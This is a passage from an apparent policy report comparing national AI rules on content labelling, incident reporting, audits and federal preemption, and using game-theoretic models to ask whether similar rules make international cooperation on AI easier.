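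China therefore has binding rules on content and mostly voluntary ones on catastrophic risk, though the planned law could change this. Unlike Kenya and Switzerland, China has frontier developers to bind, so its choice must have other reasons, perhaps including its wish to promote the industry. AI innovation and development are the first priority in the committee's principles.

### Labels on AI-generated content

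Binding rules in China, Europe, the United States and the rest of Asia are most alike on the labelling of synthetic content. Visible labels, such as a caption on a video, warn viewers. Embedded labels, such as data inside the file that software can read, help platforms recognise synthetic content after someone has cropped out the caption, although a determined person can often remove them too.

| | Who must label | Visible label | Embedded label | Penalty | In force |
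|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generators, platforms and users who post | Where content could mislead people | Yes | No separate fine; other laws apply | 1 September 2025 |
| EU | Generators embed; professional users disclose | On deepfakes and some texts on public matters | Yes | Up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026, with extra months for generators already on the market |
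| California | Generators with over a million monthly users | Companies must offer users the option | Yes, for images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | 2 August 2026; large platforms from 2027 |
| South Korea | Companies offering generative AI | On realistic fakes | An alternative to a visible label on other content | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026, with at least a year before fines |
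| India | Tools that create content, and large social platforms | Yes, or a spoken notice for audio | Yes, where technically feasible | Loss of legal immunity for users' content | 20 February 2026 |

Suppose a large company offers a video generator in China, the EU, California, South Korea and India, and somebody uses it to make a realistic clip of a flood that never happened. In China, the company must embed a label and normally add a visible one, the user must declare the clip as synthetic when posting it, and the platform must check the file. In the EU, the AI Act requires the company to embed a mark and whoever publishes the clip to tell viewers it is artificial, though this second duty does not apply to a private person who posts it for fun. In California, the company must embed a mark, offer a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting its own content. South Korea and India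 require the company to ensure that people can recognise the clip as artificial, and India also forbids the company from letting users remove the label.

The penalties differ even more. Mills reports that Chinese regulators sanctioned the video app Jianying and the generator Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking labelling rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also says labelling contributed to stricter enforcement that year. A Korean fine would hardly matter to a large company, while an Indian platform that lost its immunity could be sued over what its users post.

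It is hard to say who learned from whom. In 2021, the European Commission proposed requiring disclosure of deepfakes. Chinese rules on synthetic media required both visible and embedded marks from January 2023, before the EU had finished its law. India's draft rules of October 2025 would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of an image. The government dropped that figure because of objections raised in a consultation, before the rule had taken effect.

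The effects of labelling rules would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could post a thousand labelled clips on each platform, count how many keep their labels, and ask viewers whether they noticed them. Governments could have results within months, unlike with laws against rare catastrophes. Labelling is one of the few parts of AI governance where separate rules could soon work as experiments.

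One video generator could meet all five sets of labelling rules. It would embed a mark containing all the information that any of the rules require, put a visible label on every clip, tell users in advance that they are using AI, and provide a detection tool. China allows providers to supply a copy without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but does not require them to. California's law is a slight complication because it refers to giving users an option, and a permanent label would give them no choice. The company could solve this with a separate setting for California.

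Most companies would probably embed the mark everywhere and show the visible label only where it is required, because users dislike captions on their videos and switching the label on by country costs little. This is the divisibility Christoph describes. Text is harder to label than video. China and the EU require embedded marks in text too, but copying a paragraph into another document usually removes them. A foreign company that met every labelling rule would still have to complete China's security assessment and filing before offering a chatbot to the public there.

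## Whether similar rules make cooperation easier

A company can design one video generator to satisfy the rules of five governments that never talk to each other. Cooperation requires more from governments, such as warning each other about accidents, relying on each other's tests, or restraining their own companies on condition that others do the same. The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that governments with similar rules will find cooperation easier.

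### What similar rules save

If New York and Illinois decided to pool their incident reports, they would only have to settle who may read the reports and how to protect any secrets in them, because their laws share a definition of "critical safety incident" and a 72-hour reporting deadline. To do the same, California and the EU's AI Office would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

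Similar rules also make domestic changes easier. A legislature that already requires safety frameworks can add a clause about sharing them instead of passing a new law. Companies that already pay people to write frameworks have less reason to fight the change, and officials who read frameworks at work can understand a foreign one.

A shared vocabulary matters most for incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine who has to do what. Several systems for classifying incidents can coexist, however. Even officials using the same form can interpret it differently. The European Commission's reporting template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term, so one official could enter the day the developer fixed the system and another the day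 the harm stopped.

Governments do not need identical laws to get these savings. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends common incident categories, compatible records and safety notices that cross borders. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says companies should be able to carry their compliance work from one country to another even where the laws differ.

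Rules that are only broadly similar save negotiators much less work. The twenty middle powers use similar institutions to govern general-purpose AI, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that their rules differ in legal form, in what triggers a duty and in who bears it. Negotiators would still have to agree on all three.

### Choosing an audit standard

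Suppose governments A and B both want auditors to check frontier developers. A prefers standard X and B prefers standard Y. If they choose the same standard, each developer needs only one audit and each government can use the other's results. The table gives A's yearly payoff first and B's second.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A uses Y | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

This is a coordination problem. Both sides gain from a common choice, and neither gains by leaving it once it is made, so nobody has to police the agreement. If they settle on X, B would prefer that both had chosen Y, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 3 to 1.

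They may still take a long time to reach it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models such a dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give way. Let D be what a government gains each year from getting its preferred standard instead of the other one. Let L be what it loses each year by having no common standard instead of the less attractive one, and let r be the rate at which it discounts the future. If the two governments have equal stakes and do not settle at once, the expected delay in Fearon's model is

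D / (2rL)

In the table, D is 1 and L is 2. If both governments discount the future by 10% a year, they will argue for two and a half years on average. If the two standards were more alike, so that a government got 3.6 from its favourite and 3.4 from the other, D would fall to 0.2, L would rise to 2.4, and the expected delay would be five months. Fearon notes that when two deals are nearly identical, neither side has much reason to hold out.

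This result assumes that having two standards does as much harm as before. If X and Y are alike, an audit under one may cover most of what the other requires. If each government then gets 3 without an agreement, L is 0.4 and the expected delay is back to two and a half years. The delay does less damage, because the two governments together lose 1 a year instead of 5. But similar rules can make an agreement less urgent, so they do not necessarily bring it sooner.

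Fearon's model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can agree on something in between. Fearon thinks compromise offers would make long standoffs less likely but would not rule them out, because a government may hold out to convince the other side that it can manage without a deal.

### Keeping a strict rule

Suppose instead that both governments have adopted an identical rule that bars developers from releasing a frontier model until outsiders have tested it. Each government decides every year whether to enforce the rule or quietly let its own companies skip the test.

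| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an enforcement problem. Both governments prefer 3 each to 1 each, but each does better by being lax, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both will be lax.

Two governments can do better if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each enforces the rule until it discovers that the other has not enforced it, and then stops for good. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with the present one. The period after that has a weight of w², and so on.

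If the other side detects cheating after one period, the cheat gains 1 now, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later period, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Those losses are worth 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, which adds up to 2w/(1 − w). Cheating does not pay if

1 ≤ 2w/(1 − w), which means w ≥ 1/3

If detection takes two periods, the cheat gains 1 twice, which is worth 1 + w, and the losses start one period later, so they are worth 2w²/(1 − w). Cheating does not pay if

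1 + w ≤ 2w²/(1 − w), which means w² ≥ 1/3, or w ≥ 0.58

If detection takes four periods, cooperation requires a government to give the future a weight of at least 0.76. A government that may lose the next election, or that thinks a lead in AI could soon decide the contest, may not care that much about the future.

The two governments already have identical rules, so making the rules more alike changes none of these figures. Common reporting and audits can help only if they speed up detection, so a common form that nobody checks would make no difference. If they cut detection time from two periods to one, governments that give the next period a weight of 0.4 can keep an agreement that would otherwise collapse.

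Similarity can help indirectly if it makes the deal fairer. Fearon shows that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them. Suppose the strict rule is more expensive for B, so that B gets 2.5 from mutual strictness instead of 3. With detection after one period, B must now give the next period a weight of at least 1/2, up from 1/3, for the deal to hold. A common rule is less likely to burden one side like this if both sides already had rules close to it.

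### Deals that have to last

Earlier scholars tended to sort international issues into coordination problems and enforcement problems. Fearon argues that governments usually face both, because they have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. Governments that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat, but they bargain harder because they will have to live with the terms for longer. In the audit example, lowering the discount rate from 10% to 5% a year doubles the expected delay to five years.

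Expectations about enforcement also determine which negotiations take place. Governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they think that no deal would survive. In the 1950s, before satellites could photograph missile sites, American and Soviet arms talks were seldom serious attempts to reach a deal. In 1963 the two countries agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could easily detect. If governments today discuss reporting forms more readily than limits on AI training, it may be because they think the limits could not be enforced, and agreeing on forms would not change that.

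Fearon finds that when governments negotiate seriously, disputes over terms are often the more visible obstacle to agreement. In the world trade talks that began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. He admits that he could not test his claim about patience systematically, because it is hard to measure how much leaders value the future.

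A short-term agreement would be quicker to negotiate, since less depends on the terms, but the threat of losing it would also do less to deter cheating. Similar rules avoid this trade-off because they leave the two sides less to argue about without reducing what either would lose by cheating.

### Agreements that ask little

States comply with most of their treaties, usually without the threat of punishment. Some scholars conclude that enforcement matters little and that most breaches come from ambiguous wording or weak administrations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, suspect that compliance is high because states choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes no more mistakes after its rehearsal budget falls by three quarters, perhaps only because it now plays simpler music.

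One measure of a treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a tariff agreement, two countries that would otherwise charge 100% tariffs can keep to a 5% reduction if each would punish cheating for two periods. The deepest reduction they can sustain is about 37%, and only if each threatens to abandon the agreement for good if the other cheats.

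The history of arms control partly supports them. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members broke it more often, even though they had agreed on specific limits. It limited battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ships came closer to 36,000. One Japanese battleship weighed almost twice what Japan had announced.

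The best comparison for AI governance is the regulation of oil tankers. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but tankers commonly released several times the legal amount. In 1978, negotiators required separate ballast tanks instead, which an inspector could see in port. A ship without the right certificate could lose $20,000 for each day that a port detained it, and almost every owner complied. Both rules applied to everyone, but only the second was easy to check and expensive to break.

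On this measure, the duties that American and European rules share look shallow. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California required them to, so even full compliance would be weak evidence that governments could uphold an agreement to delay a profitable model by six months.

There are several replies to Downs and colleagues. Fearon doubts that weak enforcement was the main obstacle to deeper arms control. If it had been, he argues, leaders would have been frustrated and looked hard for better ways to monitor each other. But in 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued for holding out, because he thought the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), which answers a later study of selection effects, argues that a treaty can attract states that were already likely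 to comply and still change what they do. Evidence that states choose easy treaties does not prove that treaties are useless.

Shallow agreements can also grow. Downs and colleagues considered the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shallow because most of the cuts they counted came before states ratified it. Yet the protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals with nearly every country taking part, as Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Downs and colleagues would expect enforcement to grow as an agreement grows, and they show that this happened in trade. When states deepened their trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for an offender to block retaliation.

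Governments sometimes breach their duties by honest mistake. Similar rules help most with these breaches, because an official who is unsure what a duty means can ask a counterpart in another government who applies the same one. They do not deter a government that understands its duty and would gain by ignoring it.

### Alike for the wrong reasons

In the enforcement game, two lax governments are as similar as two strict ones, so rivalry can produce similar rules even when governments are unwilling to cooperate. If two governments weaken their rules to keep developers from leaving, researchers will record convergence, but neither government will want to be the first to tighten its rules.

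A shared minimum can also lock in a weak rule. Suppose A and B have settled on audit standard X, and experts then design a better one that would give each government 5 if both adopted it. A government that adopts it alone gets only 1, so both may stay with X. The incentive to match the other government makes the agreement easy to keep but also hard to improve. The three American states now share a gap over stolen models, and a state that closed it alone would lose some of the convenience of having matching rules. This danger is greatest when the rules must be identical, but a common text can leave room for additions such as Illinois's audit.

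Differences in rules can even support an agreement, because they give governments something to trade. Suppose government A collects detailed incident reports and government B requires advance notice of large training runs. Each loses 1 unit of benefit by sharing its information and gains 3 from receiving the other's, so a swap leaves each better off by 2. If both collected only incident reports from the same companies, they would have much less to offer each other. Fearon cites the related idea that negotiators can reach agreement more easily when they link several issues or compensate the side that gives way.

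The three objections do not refute the case for similar rules. When governments swap information, each still has to understand what it receives, which is easier with shared definitions. Each would also rather receive information than send it, which creates an enforcement problem. But the objections do show that counting shared provisions is a poor way to predict cooperation. Similar definitions are useful almost everywhere, but similar duties help only if the duties are good.

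### Sharing incident reports

Governments give up little by sharing an incident report that describes a general failure. Their main problem is agreeing on a common definition of an incident, a common form and a secure way to send reports. Definitions still differ. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have already happened, while California's does not always require this.

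When a report would embarrass a national company or reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, a government would rather read other governments' reports than send its own. Withholding is also hard to detect, because other governments may not know there was anything to report. In the earlier example of the theft in March 2027, the AI Office would learn of the stolen model within days. If it kept quiet, California's officials would have no report of their own to show that it had withheld one, because California's law would not require one.

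If California also treated the theft as an incident, the developer would have to report it to both authorities, and each could check whether the other had passed it on. A common definition could therefore help authorities detect failures to share sooner and make a sharing agreement easier to enforce. However, this check works only when the developer reports to both authorities, in which case each already has the information. If only one government knew about an incident, the other would need an independent source, such as an outside auditor or a whistleblower.

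Regulators also need legal permission to share information. SB 53's list of who may receive incident reports from California's officials leaves out foreign regulators, so even if Californian and European definitions matched perfectly, that alone would not let the AI Office read a Californian report. Governments can protect some secrets and still cooperate because, as *Physical AI* points out, records can be compatible without all being published.

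### A joint limit on training

The main difficulty with limiting how far developers may train new models is enforcement, because a country that secretly continues while others stop could take the lead. If countries measured training compute in the same units, they could agree on whether a known training run broke the limit, but they would still have to find the secret runs.

Gan models an agreement between a leading country and a follower six months behind it, loosely based on the United States and China. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader time to detect the cheating and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. If it started cheating after two years, the follower would need less than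 six months to catch up, although the visible gap has not changed.

The less time the countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents any agreement from starting. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The conclusion that growing compute leaves less time to respond depends much less on those inputs.

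The agreement is harder to keep when the countries themselves are similar. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the original cost of monitoring, no agreement is possible. Two countries with the same laws and the same view of the danger can therefore find a pause harder to sustain than a less equal pair would.

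Shared safety duties can still help, even though they do not speed up detection. In Gan's example, an agreement lasts until month 25 instead of month 19 if it commits both countries to the same verified amount of safety research. The research makes cooperation safer, so each country has more to lose by breaking the agreement. But both governments would have to do the research, so two similar laws that require companies to describe their safety work would not have this effect.

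Monitoring can deter violations without catching every one. At the start of Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovering a secret project in time is enough to deter it, because the violator would lose a great deal if caught. However, a government that cheated anyway would succeed more than two-thirds of the time, and a rival that fears losing control of its future may find that risk too great.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make violations much harder to find. Inspectors looking for a hidden data centre might miss several small ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblower programmes could still work, because workers know what they are working on wherever the chips are. Countries that agree to a joint limit would need to extend protections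 like those in California and Illinois to people who report violations to an international inspector, even when their own government ordered the work.

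## Ways to connect separate sets of rules

Governments can cooperate on AI without merging their laws. They can sign a joint statement, use a common reporting form, test models together, write the same technical standards into different laws, or accept work that a company has done for another regulator. The tightest link is one law that replaces the separate ones. Tighter links save companies more work but leave a government more exposed if its partner fails to enforce the rules.

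### A declaration without deadlines

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

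The signers of a declaration like this can have almost entirely different laws, because each signer decides what the words require of it. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken it. The commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 were also voluntary, but the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, so outsiders could check who had published one. The promise of shared alerts would be just as easy to check if the signers agreed who should receive an alert and within how many hours.

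### A common form for company reports

The G7's 2023 code of conduct gave AI developers principles to follow but no way to show they were following them. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's voluntary use, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains. The resulting Hiroshima reporting framework opened in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

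Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version also meant for small companies and those that use other companies' models. By then more than 50 companies had pledged to complete a report.

The OECD's reporting form works across very different legal systems. Fujitsu and NTT are based in Japan, which has no binding AI duties for developers, yet they pledged to answer the same questions as Google and OpenAI. But the OECD lists participants without endorsing or certifying them, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

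The answers are also hard to compare. A summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, recommends more structured guidance and clearer evidence of what companies do, as opposed to what they intend. Adding small companies may make comparison even harder, since a business that uses a chatbot faces different risks from the developer that trained it. Regulators would need another source to check whether what a company reports about itself is true.

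### Testing the same models together

Government testing bodies can produce some of that evidence themselves. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it invented facts when working from a supplied text. The pilot was meant mainly to find out how institutes could test a model together.

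Singapore led a second exercise, with nine participants, that tested two models whose weights anyone can download. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader's reliability also varied. A government that accepted an English-language test as proof of safety could therefore miss failures that affect its own citizens.

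The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although it belongs to the network and is home to most of the leading developers.

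It makes sense to agree on testing methods first. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of independent attempts. One institute gives it a single attempt and reports a 20% chance of success. Another gives it ten attempts, counts any success, and reports 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both reports are accurate, but an official comparing them might think one model was far more dangerous than the other.

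Governments can test models jointly even if their laws differ, as long as they agree on how to test. So far the network has produced better testing methods and a few shared results. It has no power to keep a model off the market, so a member that learns of a danger has to rely on its own law to act.

### Standards and matching tables

Governments can also give their laws common content by referring to the same technical standard. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Brookings describes this more strongly, as a requirement to "show alignment" with the standards, but the statute lets each developer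 choose its approach.

Standards have more legal effect in the EU. If a provider follows a European standard that the EU has formally adopted for the AI Act, authorities presume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard exists for them. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A good standard could therefore spread to countries that have never negotiated with each other about AI.

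The existing standards are better at describing procedures than at setting limits. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing risk, but a company with such a system can still accept too much risk. Governments that share the standard would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

A looser option is a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. In 2023 Singapore and NIST, the US standards agency, published one for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, a Singaporean testing framework. NIST later published another with Japan. A company that already follows one framework can use the table to see which of its existing documents will help it with the other.

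A crosswalk has no legal force, and it can make two rules look more alike than they are. A crosswalk between SB 53 and the EU's Code would put their incident-reporting duties in the same row, although only the Code covers a theft of model weights in which nobody is hurt. Crosswalks would be more useful with an extra column listing what a company that meets the first rule must still do to meet the second.

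### Accepting a report made to someone else

SB 53 goes further than a crosswalk by letting a developer meet California's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule instead. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. The federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and it violates California law if it does not. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops qualifying.

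Even voluntary federal guidance can qualify. If a developer chose this option, state law would require it to follow the guidance. The clause covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office cannot replace one to California.

California accepts compliance with a federal rule, but the federal government promises nothing in return, so this arrangement is deference. Under mutual recognition, each government would accept compliance with the other's rule. Either arrangement can rest on functional equivalence, which means comparing what two rules achieve instead of how they are worded.

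The comparison can show that one set of rules is stricter on some points and looser on others. Suppose California considered accepting reports made under the EU's Code. The Code is stricter about stolen weights, but its shortest deadline is two days, while California allows only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger. California could sensibly accept the European report except in emergencies. The AI Office could not accept Californian reports in return, because it would never hear about some thefts. Regulators may therefore have to grant recognition one provision at a time, and sometimes in one direction only.

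### Chemical tests that forty countries accept

The OECD has run a successful system of mutual recognition, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, since 1981. If a laboratory tests a chemical by an OECD method and follows the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, authorities in every participating country must accept the data. A pesticide maker can then pay for one animal study instead of repeating it for each market. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

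Participants promise to accept the data but not each other's conclusions, so one government can ban a pesticide and another can allow it after reading the same study. Their chemicals laws can differ widely as long as their laboratories work in the same way.

The system's rules on laboratories originated after American officials discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had falsified safety studies. The United States responded with rules on how laboratories must run studies and keep records, and the OECD adopted similar principles. Each participating country now inspects its own laboratories, and officials from other countries periodically evaluate the inspectors. Governments in the system trust each other's enforcement because they can check it in this way. Countries outside the OECD, including India and South Africa, have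 joined on the same terms.

AI regulators could copy the arrangement. The AI Office might accept a British evaluator's test results and still decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Regulators would first need settled test methods, which the international network is only beginning to develop. AI test data would also go out of date sooner than chemical test data, because a developer can retrain a model or change its filters the week after a test.

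### Data transfers that failed in court

The EU and the United States have had much more trouble with personal data. Under the Safe Harbour arrangement of 2000, an American company could receive Europeans' data if it declared that it would follow a set of privacy principles. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against companies that broke this commitment, and the European Commission decided that the arrangement gave adequate protection. More than 4,000 companies joined.

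In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the decision in a case that began with a complaint about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The court objected that American authorities could get generalised access to the data and that Europeans could not effectively challenge this. The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until July 2020. It provided an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance, but the court found that the ombudsperson lacked independence and could not bind the intelligence agencies. A third arrangement, with a new review court, followed in 2023, and the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

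The first two arrangements would have failed even if the rules for companies had been more similar. The court required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and American surveillance law did not meet that standard, whatever companies promised. European authorities could rely on the FTC to police companies, but that gave them no assurance about what the US government would do with the data.

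The same difficulty could arise with AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. Each side could therefore recognise the other's rules for companies and still worry about how the other's security services might use a model.

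### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose making trade conditional on whether a jurisdiction enforces minimum standards for AI. A new international organisation would set the standards and certify jurisdictions, not companies. Participating governments would ban imports of products that depend on AI from any jurisdiction without a certificate. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to such jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues draw on civil aviation, where an international body audits how well each government oversees safety.

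The proposal requires governments' rules to match only up to a minimum standard, and a government could add stricter rules. It also avoids sending international inspectors into private companies, which might fear exposing their trade secrets. The penalty is automatic and expensive, as it was for oil tankers without the right certificate.

The threat of exclusion works best against countries that others can exclude without much harm to themselves. If the United States lost its certificate, the EU would have to shut out most of the leading models and much of the software built on them. European businesses would suffer at once, and the certifying body would face great pressure to overlook the failure. The proposal has not been tried, so nobody knows whether governments would carry out the threat against a country with frontier developers.

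### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress has struggled to replace state AI laws with a common rule. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill that November (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, he threatened some states' federal broadband money and told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

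The order had some effect anyway. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat to broadband money helped persuade Virginia's lawmakers to hold back, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the laws it considered onerous. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Such pressure can end a state's experiment without creating a national rule to replace it.

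Members of Congress have since proposed several such rules.

| Proposal | What would happen to state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | States could not specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years | Sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting; no expiry date | In committee |
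| Floor version of the FRONTIER Act (November) | Stricter state laws would stand, and weaker ones would give way | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | States could adopt stronger protections | Outline only |

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. LawAI, a legal research institute, advised against passing it as written, but argued that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

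The FRONTIER Act moved in that direction. Its preemption clause covers only three subjects, and states could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. The clause bars "new substantive obligations", but it appears to cover existing laws too. It also stops states from enforcing such obligations, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets.

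### The case for one national rule

The White House argued in March 2026 that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praises the act's uniform standards as an alternative to a fifty-state patchwork. A single federal rule would also help connect US rules with those of other countries, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and a federal agency could negotiate for the whole country.

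The bill's strongest point is that it would do things the three states do not. It would count any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would cover start-ups that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years if their revenue in that period exceeds $50 million, whereas the state laws require annual revenue of more than $500 million. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, not just whether they follow their own frameworks.

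The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. States would lose the power to write their own rules on these subjects, but they could still act if the federal government ignored a violation.

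### The case for letting states continue

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argues that states have acted for two decades while Congress stalled. His organisation thinks the July bill is better, but its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California and Illinois already protect whistleblowers who report them.

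The bill would also be hard to correct. It would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation, but not lower it. If smaller models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law, and until it did, states could not impose disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties for those models.

Timing is also a problem. Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027. The preemption clause has no delayed start, so California would lose the power to enforce its safety-framework requirement that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to write minimum requirements for federal frameworks, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their frameworks. For up to a year, there might be no American law requiring a large developer to publish a safety framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute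 for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's proposals, warned of this kind of gap. Congress could avoid it by letting each state duty continue until the matching federal one begins.

Harmonising rules after separate trials works best when the trials have shown which approach is best, but Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit nationwide, so Congress would be adopting Illinois's approach before any of its audits had been completed. The Act would also prevent other states from trying a different kind of audit.

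### A floor or a ceiling

A federal floor avoids much of this conflict. Every large developer would have to meet the national minimum, and states could still test stricter rules. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) chose this approach for their SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers.

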